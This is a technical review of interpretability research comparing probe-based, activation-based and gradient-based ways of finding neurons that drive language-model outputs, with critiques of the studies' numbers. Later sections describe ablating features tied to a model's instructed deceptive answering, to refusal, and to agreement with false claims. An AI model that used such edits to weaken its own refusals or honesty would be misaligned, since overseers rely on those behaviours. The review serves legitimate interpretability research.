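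Lee, Sun and colleagues then set the success neurons' activations to zero and applied the logit lens to 300 correct attempts. They report the average probabilities, and the last layer's averages show where the lost probability went.

| Attempt and intervention | Most probable next tokens |
|---|---|
| Correct, no intervention | "this" 0.98, "yes" 0.02 |
| Correct, success neurons at zero | "this" 0.54, "yes" 0.31, "works" 0.04, "not" 0.03 |
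| Correct, attention heads disabled | "not" 0.21, a blank 0.18 |
| Incorrect, no intervention | "not" 0.25, a blank 0.18 |

The printed probabilities support the figure of 0.54 for "this" rather than the 0.70 in the running text. The May 2025 version still contains this conflict. A caption in the appendix gives 0.51 for "this" and 0.49 for "not", but "not" received only 0.03 in the printed probabilities, so the two were not nearly tied, at least in that run.

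Most of the lost probability went to "yes", another way of accepting the solution. "This", "yes" and "works" still have a combined probability of 0.89. Without intervention, "yes" leads in layer 31 and "this" gradually replaces it by layer 36. Setting the success neurons to zero leaves the replacement incomplete. The neurons therefore seem to affect how the model words its approval more than whether it approves.

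The figures for "not" are harder to interpret. The model always writes "not" after a failed attempt, so the probability of "not" at the bracket should be close to 1, but the average is only 0.25. Other probable tokens include digits and an equals sign, which suggests that the averages include positions in the middle of a calculation, so the similarity between the last two rows of the table is weaker evidence than it appears.

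### Disabling the attention heads

In a second test, the model generated text for 300 puzzles that it normally solves and marks as solved. The team switched off some components whenever the model was about to mark an attempt as right or wrong. They counted an intervention as successful if the model found the solution within 100 tokens but did not mark it as correct, and as partially successful if the model marked a correct attempt as wrong but still gave it as the answer.

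Heads counted as relevant if they put at least 10% of their attention on the target number when the model had just produced the right result. The study reports 33 such heads out of 576, nearly all in layers 1 to 22, but uses 25 in the interventions. Disabling these 25 stopped verification almost every time, and so did disabling only three of them, heads 10, 11 and 14 in layer 17. In one puzzle with the target 62, the model calculated 68 − 11 + 5 = 62 and then wrote "not 62".

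Silencing neurons had weaker effects. Zeroing both the success and the failure neurons worked better than zeroing the success neurons alone. The team attributes this to inactive failure neurons, whose negative activations push towards success. The study shows all these rates as bars without printed values, so they can't be compared exactly.

The two neuron interventions may differ in the layers they cover as well as in the type of neuron. According to the study, the intervention on success neurons covered 50 per layer in layers 18 to 36, or 0.45% of all neurons. But 50 neurons in each of those 19 layers make 950, or only about 0.24%. The stated 0.45% matches 50 neurons per layer across all 36 layers. If the success neurons came from half the layers and the combined set from all of them, the additional layers could explain part of the combined set's advantage.

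The bar chart includes a baseline for each group of heads but none for the neurons. The drop from 0.98 to 0.54 is large for less than 1% of the neurons, but without a comparison with matched random neurons, we can't conclude that the probe identified the ones that matter.

Disabling the three heads also reduced the activations of most of the top success neurons to near zero, and many became negative. An earlier blog post from the project, *The Role of Attention for TinyZero Countdown* (2025), reported the same effect from disabling 29 heads, picked by eye, on one puzzle. This effect and the weak effect of silencing the neurons place the neurons downstream of the decision. The heads bring in the information that the result matches the target, and the neurons turn part of that information into words of approval.

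A more direct test would disable the heads and set the success neurons back to their usual activations. If the model accepted its solution again, the neurons would be enough to produce that decision without the heads. If it still wrote "not", the heads must also act through other components.

Disabling the three heads in layer 17 can't change the hidden states of earlier layers on the same text. Probes in those layers are usually over 90% accurate beyond the first few, so they would still detect a solution while the model rejects it. The model needs these heads to act on information that probes can read well before layer 17.

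### Scoring heads by the neurons they activate

The team found the three heads by asking which of the 25 could most strongly activate the success neurons, judging from the weights alone. Suppose a head puts all its attention on one token with hidden state y. It then writes My, where M is a matrix made from the head's weights. If the neuron received only this output, its activation would be

φ(gᵢ·My) × (uᵢ·My) = φ(aᵢ·y) × (bᵢ·y)

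with aᵢ = Mᵀgᵢ and bᵢ = Mᵀuᵢ. The vectors aᵢ and bᵢ express the neuron's gate and linear input weights in terms of the token that the head reads. To get a score that doesn't depend on any particular y, the team computes

score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ φ(aᵢⱼ) bᵢⱼ

where i runs over N success neurons and j over the dimensions of the hidden state. The inner sum adds up the activations that the neuron would have if y were 1 in one dimension and 0 in all others, taking each dimension in turn. For small entries, φ(z) is close to z/2, so the inner sum is about half of aᵢ·bᵢ. A head thus scores high if it passes similar parts of the earlier token's hidden state to the neuron's gate and to its linear input.

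Lee, Sun and colleagues compare this new score with the composition score, an existing measure of how strongly two components in different layers can communicate. For weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the composition score is |W₁W₂| / (|W₁| |W₂|), where |W| is the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. The new score isn't divided by the size of the weights, so heads with large weights have an advantage. It also doesn't account for the actual hidden states, how heads interact, or what the layers between the head and the neuron do.

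The team disabled heads in order of their score until verification failed every time, counting partial successes. They repeated this with other values of N and other rankings of the same 25 heads.

| Ranking | Heads disabled before verification always failed |
|---|---|
| Score with 200 neurons | 3 |
| Score with 100 neurons | 6 |
| Attention on the target number | 8 |
| Score with 300 neurons | 12 |
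| Score with 50 neurons | 15 |
| Similarity to the neurons' average input weights | 17 |
| Similarity to the probe | 17 |

(For 100 neurons, the study prints a count of 100 but lists six heads.)

The neurons helped, but less than the figure of three heads suggests. The attention filter had already reduced 576 heads to 25 without using any neurons, and ranking those 25 by attention alone needed only eight. The score did better with 100 or 200 neurons and worse with 50 or 300. Ranking by similarity to the probe needed 17, which is hardly better than a random order. Disabling the three heads is enough, and in a random order of the 25, the last of them comes at position 19.5 on average. A random ranking would therefore need at most about 20 heads on average, provided that disabling extra heads doesn't restore verification.

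Head 14 in layer 17 is in all seven sets, but head 11 is missing from one and head 10 from another. Verification can be disabled in several ways, so the team claims to have found a critical component rather than the whole mechanism. They also chose the number of heads based on how well the intervention worked, so a new set of puzzles would be a fairer test of the final three.

The study describes a region of hidden states for self-verification, in which all the success neurons have positive activations. A gated neuron's activation is positive when gᵢ·x and uᵢ·x have the same sign. Replacing x with −x flips both signs, so the opposite hidden state is also in the region. Being in the region therefore can't by itself mean that the model has found a solution. The size of the activations also matters, because a negative gᵢ·x gives only a small activation unless uᵢ·x is very large in magnitude.

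### The base model and a larger reasoning model

Lee, Sun and colleagues also report similar components in Qwen2.5-3B before reinforcement learning. This suggests that training on Countdown mostly used a mechanism the model already had.

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, where the team selected neurons with a converted probe, the result depended heavily on the attention threshold used to choose which heads to disable. With the original threshold of 10% attention on the target, disabling the heads succeeded fully in only 0.4% of cases and partially in another 25%. The team thinks that heads just below the threshold compensated for the disabled ones, so they lowered it to 5% for their main experiment. At 2.5%, the intervention disabled so many heads that the model often stopped following the format. The result is less convincing than the one in the small model because only a rather narrow range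 of thresholds disables enough heads without damaging the model.

Countdown is also an unusually easy case because the prompt contains the right answer. To check a proof or a historical claim, a model has to rely on what it learned in training. The team speculates that similar components are involved in those checks, but expects them to be harder to find.

### Neurons for place and date

Two years earlier, Gurnee and Tegmark had compared neurons with probes to find out whether Llama-2 models use the coordinates and dates that a probe can read. Their datasets included 39,585 places around the world, 37,539 historical figures and 31,321 songs, films and books. On names held back from training, the probes explained 88% of the variance in world coordinates in the 7-billion-parameter model and 91% in the 70-billion-parameter model. They explained 79% and 89% for release dates, but only 22% and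 36% for places in New York City.

A probe can predict latitude well even if the model doesn't represent latitude. The model could have one direction for each country, and the probe could add these up, weighting each by the country's latitude. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out all places in one country and trained the probe on the rest. They measured the error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the true location than the prediction for the place itself, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, leaving out the country raised its error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map, but at the wrong distance. For historical figures from a missing century, the error hardly changed (0.115 to 0.119). Dates therefore look more like a continuous scale than places do, and Gurnee and Tegmark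 don't rule out that the model represents places as a hierarchy of regions.

They then searched for neurons with input or output weights close to the probes. Projecting hidden states onto the weights of neuron 3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B gave a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. That correlation measures what a probe made from the neuron's weights could read, which can differ from what the neuron does. Llama-2's layers are gated, so the neuron's activation depends on two sets of input weights. If the projection used the value vector, it didn't involve the neuron's activation at all.

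### Changing single neurons

An appendix describes two kinds of intervention. In the first, Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model prompts saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19", so that the next token determines the decade. They fixed the activation of neuron 3610 on all tokens and repeated this for a series of values. Changing the value could change the predicted decade for all three works. For comparison, they did the same with the first nine neurons of the layer.

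This supports the idea that the neuron's value vector affects dates, but it doesn't show that the neuron determines the decade in an ordinary run. The nine comparison neurons would also be more informative if their value vectors were of similar length.

For the other intervention, they set one neuron at a time to zero on Wikipedia articles about places and contemporary art, and listed the ten contexts in which next-token prediction worsened most.

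| Neuron in Llama-2-7B | Contexts that suffered most | Largest increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Space neuron 7573, layer 20 | Climate codes, seasons and temperatures | 2.11 |
| Space neuron 7423, layer 20 | "Europe" in five of ten, other regions, years | 1.97 |
| Time neuron 9387, layer 18 | Mostly titles of songs and albums | 2.25 |
| Time neuron 3610, layer 19 | Mostly titles, and two years | 1.08 |

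An increase of 2.11 means the probability of the correct token fell to about an eighth of its original value. The climate codes depend strongly on latitude, so they make sense for a space neuron. The neuron associated with "Europe" could equally well encode a region, an alternative explanation that the test with missing countries did not rule out.

The role of the time neurons is less clear. Neuron 3610 has the best documented correlation with dates, yet in seven of its ten worst contexts the next token is a word or part of a word, usually from a title or name. The date may help the model guess which single came from which album, or the neuron may have another role in titles.

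These lists contain only the ten worst cases, and a similar list could be made for any neuron. The articles were about places and art, so climate codes and song titles would be common in lists for other neurons too. It would be more informative to compare the average increase in loss on contexts that require a date or a location with the increase for matched neurons, but the appendix doesn't include that comparison.

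### How strong is the evidence?

Gurnee and Tegmark call the existence of these neurons "very strong evidence" that the model has learned features for place and time and uses them. They argue that the neurons, unlike the probes, were trained without coordinates or dates as labels. The model was trained only to predict text, so a neuron with weights close to a date probe probably exists because dates help with prediction. They also treat the probe as an approximate upper limit on how well the model represents place and time, and a single neuron as a lower limit.

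This is a good argument that the feature is not an artifact of the probe, but the way the neurons were selected weakens it. Llama-2-7B has about 350,000 neurons, and the search picks those closest to a direction that predicts the date. Some of these neurons would correlate with dates even if the model never used them to represent dates. Repeating the search with random directions, or with a probe for an unrelated property, would show how large this effect is.

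The claim that the model uses this information also requires evidence from interventions. The appendix provides some for four neurons, most directly in the experiment on decades. However, Gurnee and Tegmark chose the penalty of their ridge probes for accuracy. Emneby and colleagues, who studied birth years in the same model, recommend choosing it by the effect of interventions, because the most accurate direction need not be the one the model uses. Gurnee and Tegmark's results make it likely that Llama-2 uses some information about place and time. They are weaker evidence that the selected neurons are important to that use, and Gurnee and Tegmark expect such features to be spread over many neurons.

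### Board games as a stricter test

Models trained on board games allow a more exact test, because a program can calculate the true state of the board after every move. Gurnee and Tegmark cite Li and colleagues, who trained a transformer to predict Othello moves and found that it represents the board, and Nanda and colleagues, who found that these representations are linear. Researchers can therefore use a probe to find a direction for the state of each square and compare those directions with the neurons' value vectors.

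Interventions can be more informative in Othello than for places and dates, because the colours of the discs determine which moves are legal. If a neuron's output marks a certain disc as black, silencing the neuron should lower the probability of exactly those moves that are legal only because the disc is black, and may raise the probability of moves that the black disc had made illegal. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so finding it would support the claim that the neuron drives these predictions through the state of that square. This is more specific evidence than a drop in the probability of "this" or a higher loss on song titles.

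## Selection by activation and gradient compared with selection by probe

Cosine similarity with a probe is one way to choose which neurons to test. Researchers also rank neurons by how active they are on relevant texts, how sensitive the output is to them, how much they add to a token's score, and how much the output changes when they are removed. None of these other rankings requires a probe, so training one is worthwhile only if it leads to drivers that the others miss or helps explain what the drivers do.

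### What each ranking computes

The simplest rival is the activation difference, a neuron's average activation on texts with the concept minus its average on texts without it:

dᵢ = mᵢ(concept) − mᵢ(neutral)

Selection by activation takes one forward pass per text and ignores the value vector. A neuron that activates strongly on insults therefore scores high regardless of what its value vector adds to the residual stream.

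The other rankings need a number F to explain, such as the log-probability of the next token or the lead of "true" over "false". Gradient times activation is

mᵢ × ∂F/∂mᵢ

where the derivative ∂F/∂mᵢ is the rate at which F changes with the neuron's activation. If F were a straight line in mᵢ, this product would be exactly what F loses when the neuron is at zero. One backward pass, which computes derivatives from the output back through the layers, gives the score of every neuron at once.

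This score is closely related to the probe contribution, mᵢ(w·vᵢ). A neuron affects the rest of the model only by adding mᵢvᵢ to the hidden state, so the chain rule gives

mᵢ × ∂F/∂mᵢ = mᵢ(g·vᵢ)

where g is the gradient of F with respect to the hidden state after the neuron's layer. The two scores differ only in the direction they compare with the value vector. The probe direction w comes from labels and is the same for every text, whereas g comes from the model's own later layers and changes from text to text.

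The gradient can mislead when F is strongly nonlinear. Suppose there are only two tokens, the answer leads by 5 points, and one neuron supplies 6 points of that lead. The answer's probability is 0.993, so its log-probability barely responds to small changes in the lead. Gradient times activation predicts that removing the neuron lowers the log-probability by 0.04, but the true drop is 1.31. Using the lead as F avoids the error here. Integrated gradients is a more general remedy. It averages the derivative over activations between zero and the actual value, and needs one forward and one backward pass per step.

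Direct contribution to a token's score, mᵢ(eₜ·vᵢ), has the same form, with the token's output embedding as the direction. Ablation measures a neuron's effect rather than estimating it. *NEAT* uses the standard version as a baseline, which takes the log-probability of the model's top token in the intact model and subtracts that token's log-probability with one neuron switched off. This requires a separate forward pass for every neuron.

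| Ranking | Score | Passes for 1,000 texts in GPT-2 medium | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with a probe | cos(w, vᵢ) | None, once the probe exists | How active the neuron is |
| Activation difference | mᵢ(concept) − mᵢ(neutral) | 1,000 forward | What the neuron writes |
| Direct contribution | mᵢ(eₜ·vᵢ) | 1,000 forward | Effects through later layers |
| Gradient times activation | mᵢ(g·vᵢ) | 1,000 forward, 1,000 backward | Curvature in the model's response |
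| Ablation of single neurons | F(intact) − F(mᵢ = 0) | About 98 million forward | Neurons that can replace each other |

Ranking neurons by ablating them one at a time takes the most compute, but it is still an imperfect standard because it would have missed all six neurons that promote a vowel after "an" in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Locating toxicity by activation differences

Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, applied activation differences to five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They used 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral prompts from each of two datasets, one of which pairs each toxic sentence with a neutral sentence of the same meaning. They scored each layer by the sum of its absolute differences and called the 10% of its entries with the largest differences "toxic neurons". Because this rule labels 10% of every layer as toxic, even in layers unrelated to toxicity,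 they also reported what share of the layer's score came from those entries. They appear to have averaged the outputs of whole layers, in which case their "neurons" would be dimensions of the layer output, each of which sums contributions from thousands of feed-forward neurons.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the differences were largest in feed-forward layers 1 to 5, whereas the toxic value vectors that Lee, Bai and colleagues listed for GPT-2 medium came from layers 12 to 19 of 24. The models differ, but the methods also measure different things. Early layers process the words of the prompt, which differ between a toxic sentence and its neutral paraphrase, so a large difference there may reflect recognition of an insult. A value vector close to a toxicity probe is instead a candidate for producing an insult in the model's output.

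Beniwal and Singh also located toxicity by comparing the size of gradients on toxic and neutral inputs. This pointed to early layers in TinyLlama and to layers 19 to 23 in Llama-3.2-3B. Editing the feed-forward layers they found lowered the share of unsafe outputs by 6.4 and 5.6 percentage points, according to one of their two safety classifiers, while editing attention layers raised it by 4.6 and 3.6 points. These edits change whole layers, so they don't test individual neurons. Beniwal and Singh conclude that toxicity is hard to localize because its position varies between models.

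Activations can also carry information about a concept without that information being specific to particular neurons. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) describes classifiers that detect factual errors in a model's output from the activations of selected feed-forward neurons. In a Qwen model, the selected neurons did no better than random neurons from the same layers, regardless of how many neurons the classifier used. Selection helped in a Mistral model when the classifier used up to 64 neurons, and helped slightly in a Llama model with up to 128. A few hundred random neurons recovered much of the signal. A strong correlation between a neuron's activation and a concept is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has a special role.

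### Direct effect on the answer

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, score a feed-forward neuron by how much it raises the log-probability of the correct token t:

log p(t | x + mᵢvᵢ) − log p(t | x)

Here x is the hidden state just before the feed-forward layer adds its output, and p is the probability from applying the output embeddings directly to that state, as the logit lens does. Unlike mᵢ(eₜ·vᵢ), this score also depends on how the neuron affects competing tokens. A neuron that adds 3 to the answer's logit and 1 to every other token's has the same effect on the probabilities as one that adds 6 and 4, and both get the same score.

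They compared this score with seven others on questions whose answers are languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They used 1,350 sentences for GPT-2 large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each sentence and each score, they zeroed the ten highest-ranked neurons and measured the probability of the correct answer.

| How the ten neurons were chosen | GPT-2 large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
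| No neurons removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log-probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Log-probability from the neuron's output alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Increase in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Absolute activation divided by the answer's rank in the token list | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| The answer's rank in the token list | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Length of the value vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Absolute activation times length | 8.1% | 22.6% |
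| Absolute activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Like cosine similarity, the answer's rank in a neuron's token list depends only on the weights. Choosing neurons by this rank lowered the answer's probability by 18% in GPT-2 and 16% in Llama, relative to the intact model. Choosing them by activation alone raised it slightly. Combining rank and activation lowered it by 44% in GPT-2 and 40% in Llama. On real neurons, direction and activation were far more useful together than separately, which is a good reason to rank by probe contribution instead of cosine similarity.

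The comparison covers only single answer words, though, and a probe for a broad concept may behave differently. The best-performing score is also a change in log-probability, so it resembles the outcome that the test measures. Yu and Ananiadou left gradient methods for future work.

The scores in their table all measure direct effects. To find neurons that act through other components, they identified the attention components that contribute most to the answer, then looked for early feed-forward neurons whose value vectors activate those components. Intervening on 1,000 such neurons per sentence lowered the answer's probability by 95% in both models, compared with about 1% for random neurons. Most of these neurons had no interpretable token list. A ranking by similarity to a last-layer probe would probably miss them too, because they don't need to write in the direction of the answer.

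### A probe and a gradient on the same features

*Decodability is Not Causality*, a September 2026 preprint, contains the closest direct comparison between a probe and a gradient. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct received factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and had to reply "True" or "False". The paper ranks the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 in two ways. The first ranking orders them by |w·fᵢ|, where w is the direction of a truth probe and fᵢ is the direction of feature i. The second orders them by the average size of the gradient of F with respect to the feature's activation, where F is the score of "True" minus the score of "False".

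The probe direction separated true from false statements almost perfectly. It resembles a class-mean difference because it comes from a regression that predicts the hidden state from the labels. Using the pattern instead of the classifier's weights therefore doesn't explain away the results. The researchers rejected an ordinary logistic probe because its top features depended too much on the penalty. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but only about 4 of its top 30 features without a penalty remained under the strongest penalty.

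The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, against 0.6 expected by chance, and their rank correlation over all features was 0.10. When the contributions of features high in both rankings were subtracted from the hidden state, 13% to 27% of the answers flipped, compared with 6% for features high only in the probe ranking. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

Repeated runs with 16 features per set gave a fuller comparison.

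| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-aware selection | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Dot product with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features closest to the probe moved the probe's score about three times as far as the shared features did, but flipped half as many answers. Selecting features by gradient alone did no better than selecting them by probe alone. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the direction affected the answers even though most of the features best aligned with it did not.

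The activation-aware selection learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature, so that the weighted sum of activation times dot product reproduces the probe's score with as few features as possible. This is close to ranking features by probe contribution. The selection shared only 3 of its 16 features with the ranking by dot product, yet it flipped almost as many answers as removing the entire direction.

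The study is therefore stronger evidence against ignoring activation than against using a probe. Its gradient ranking also ignores activation, and the study does not include a ranking by gradient times activation. The paper suggests that the shared features work well because they are both active and aligned. But its gradient ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with average activation, so a high gradient rank is weak evidence that a feature is active.

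On statements that the researchers had not used for ranking, removing the shared features flipped 12.2% and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5%, a much smaller gap than in the main result. Of 800 statements, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", so the features seem to control a leaning towards "True" rather than honesty. The share of flips peaked at 31% with 96 features removed and fell to 10% with 126. The lowest-ranked features pushed the other way, which is possible because both rankings ignore signs.

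The main results cover one probe, one layer and one model. A second attempt, with a probe for dishonest code in Qwen3-8B, failed an initial check because the autoencoder's features preserved only 26% of the probe's score. Features also differ from neurons in that they describe the whole hidden state, whichever layers wrote it, and very few are active at once. Feed-forward neurons are active more often, so leaving out activation may do less harm when ranking them, though Yu and Ananiadou's results suggest that it still does a lot.

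### Association and intervention effects

In a related study, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared the size and sign of a feature's association with the answer and its intervention effect. They examined features in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers. Their probe is a regression that predicts the answer's log-probability from one feature's score at the last token. Its slope β measures association as the difference in the answer's log-probability between prompts whose feature scores differ by one unit. The intervention effect is the change in log-probability when the experimenter moves the hidden state along the feature's direction.

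For the features with the largest slopes, the median intervention effect was only 0.25% to 0.76% of the slope, depending on the model. The gradient predicted the measured effect almost exactly for small changes. When Guo and colleagues zeroed single features, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe in 17% to 35%. They counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe predicts zero for any feature that is active only earlier in the prompt, because it reads only the last token. The probe's low figures therefore don't mean that its sign is usually reversed.

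A strong association can exist without an effect if the hidden state stores a value twice, as in Jiang's example. When the model uses only the second copy, a probe on the first predicts the output with a slope of 1, but changing the first copy does not change the output.

The difference between the probe's prediction and the gradient's is the exact sum of three parts. The first comes from other information that varies with the feature across prompts, as in this example. The second arises when the slope across prompts differs from the model's sensitivity to small changes on each prompt. The third arises when the size of the intervention varies with that sensitivity, as it does in ablation, where the change is large only on prompts that activate the feature.

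More data of the same kind wouldn't close the gap. Guo and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of possible models, activations and outputs on ordinary prompts can't determine the effect of moving the hidden state in a direction along which it never varies on those prompts. Two models can have the same activations and outputs on every such prompt and still respond differently to the intervention. A gradient provides the missing information because it comes from the model's own computation.

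The choice of score affected which features would be selected. Ranking features by gradient identified the one with the largest steering effect in 16 of 28 comparisons, compared with 3 for an importance test based on activations and outputs and 1 for the probe slope. Sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient also had larger average ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe slope in every model and task. They had larger effects than sets chosen by activation difference in most cases. However, the importance test produced better sets than the gradient in Gemma-2-2B.

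These results favour the gradient for predicting the effects of interventions, which is what it estimates, but they don't show that it finds features for a particular concept. The probe here also predicts the model's output from one feature, whereas a toxicity probe predicts a label from the whole hidden state. The gradient's prediction was also off by more than half in most cases when the team moved the hidden state by five times a feature's highest observed activation.

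### Comparisons on feed-forward neurons

No published study appears to rank feed-forward neurons both by cosine with a trained concept probe and by gradient, and then intervene on equal numbers from each list. The nearest test comes from Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*. They score a neuron by

(u·vᵢ) × (mᵢ(x′) − mᵢ(x))

where u is the average output embedding of words that open a refusal minus that of words that open a compliant answer, and x′ is an altered version of prompt x. This is the change in probe contribution, with a direction made from token embeddings instead of a trained probe. It takes two forward passes per prompt and no backward pass.

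Selection by probe was compared with gradient methods in six models by zeroing the top 50 neurons on each method's list and measuring how much the lead of refusal words over compliant words fell.

| Model | Gradient | Gradient times activation | Integrated gradients | Direction times activation change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 32% | 30% | 30% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52% | 45% | 38% | 61% |
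| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 47% | 63% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41% | 55% | 64% | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21% | 40% | 49% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 42% | 43% | 30% |

Integrated gradients did best in four models, and the score that combines activation with a fixed direction did best in one. With only ten neurons, the fixed-direction score did better in two Qwen models and worse in both Llama models, so this score is competitive with gradients. Liu and colleagues argue that gradient methods find neurons that are important for any task. That seems too strong, because one can take the gradient of the same difference between refusal and compliance.

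The signs matter here too. When neurons were ranked only by the size of their activation change, zeroing 50 had less effect than zeroing 10, because some of the extra neurons pushed in the opposite direction. When they were ranked by the full score, the sum of their contributions predicted the effect of zeroing them well in Qwen3-4B, with an error of 3.7% for 50 neurons, but in Llama-3.2-3B the actual effect was 11% to 37% larger than predicted.

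Even this combined score can be high for neurons that have no effect on a behaviour. Liu and colleagues applied it to eight behaviours of Qwen3-4B and found high-scoring neurons for all of them. Zeroing the top neurons strongly affected refusal and agreement with false claims, but had no effect on the other six behaviours, which included language choice, factual recall and arithmetic.

The results are more favourable to selection by direction for the 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, which *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) selected using directions trained on interventions. In the study's tests, the model answered one type of question about the time of day with 86% accuracy, and with 79% accuracy when every other neuron in that layer was set to zero. Zeroing only the 28 reduced accuracy to 48%, and reversing the signs of their activations reduced it to 17%.

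Shilov and colleagues checked how many of these neurons gradient times activation would find. Besides the 17 of 28 for addition, its top 40 neurons included 20 of the 26 relevant to hours, 13 of the 16 for months and 14 of the 15 for weekdays. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.1 neurons. Selection by direction and by gradient thus agreed far better than in the truth study, perhaps because the direction came from interventions instead of labels.

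Rankings can agree and still be wrong, however, because methods that rely on similar calculations tend to agree even on their mistakes. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compares methods that each select 30% of the units in a model, measuring overlap as the number of units on both lists divided by the number on either. Gradient-based and similar attribution methods had an average overlap of 0.63 to 0.68. In feed-forward layers, lists based on weight size or activation overlapped by about 0.44 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.37 in Qwen3-8B, against 0.18 for random lists. The attribution methods also favoured early and middle layers, while rankings based on weight size favoured late ones, which is another reason to match control neurons by layer.

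### Combining the methods

The methods provide different information, so it makes sense to use them in sequence. A probe connects neurons to a concept, activations and gradients show which neurons the model is using, and an intervention tests whether those neurons drive the output.

1. Train a probe for the concept and compute the class-mean difference from the same hidden states.
2. Run the model on matched texts with and without the concept, and compute each neuron's change in probe contribution. This requires only forward passes and removes neurons that point towards the probe but are never active.
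3. Choose an output to explain, such as the lead of swear words over neutral ones, and compute gradient times activation with its sign. To explain a difference between two texts, multiply the gradient by the change in activation instead.
4. Keep the neurons that are high in both rankings and have the same sign in both. Record those that are high in only one, because they help to interpret the result.
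5. Intervene on the selected neurons as a group, on new prompts and against matched random controls.

If no single word represents the concept, step 3 can use the gradient of a last-layer probe's score instead. This gradient includes the effect of later layers, but it explains the probe's score rather than the model's output, so the output has to be measured separately during the intervention.

| Probe contribution | Gradient times activation | Likely role |
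|---|---|---|
| High | High | Candidate for driving the output through the concept |
| High | Low | Moves the probe, but the output may not depend on it |
| Low | High | Affects the output in another way, or prepares the concept for later layers |
| Low | Low | Probably irrelevant, unless it is a backup for another neuron |

Requiring a high position in both rankings discards early neurons whose output later layers turn into the concept. Testing the neurons that are high only in the gradient ranking as a separate group would show how much this loss matters.

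The same procedure could supply the missing comparison on neurons. In GPT-2 medium, one could select 128 neurons by cosine with the toxicity probe, 128 by probe contribution and 128 by gradient times activation, then zero each group separately while the model continues the 1,199 prompts used in the toxicity studies. Generating 20 tokens per prompt for these three groups, 20 matched random groups and an unmodified run would take about 575,000 token steps, which is little computation for a model of that size.
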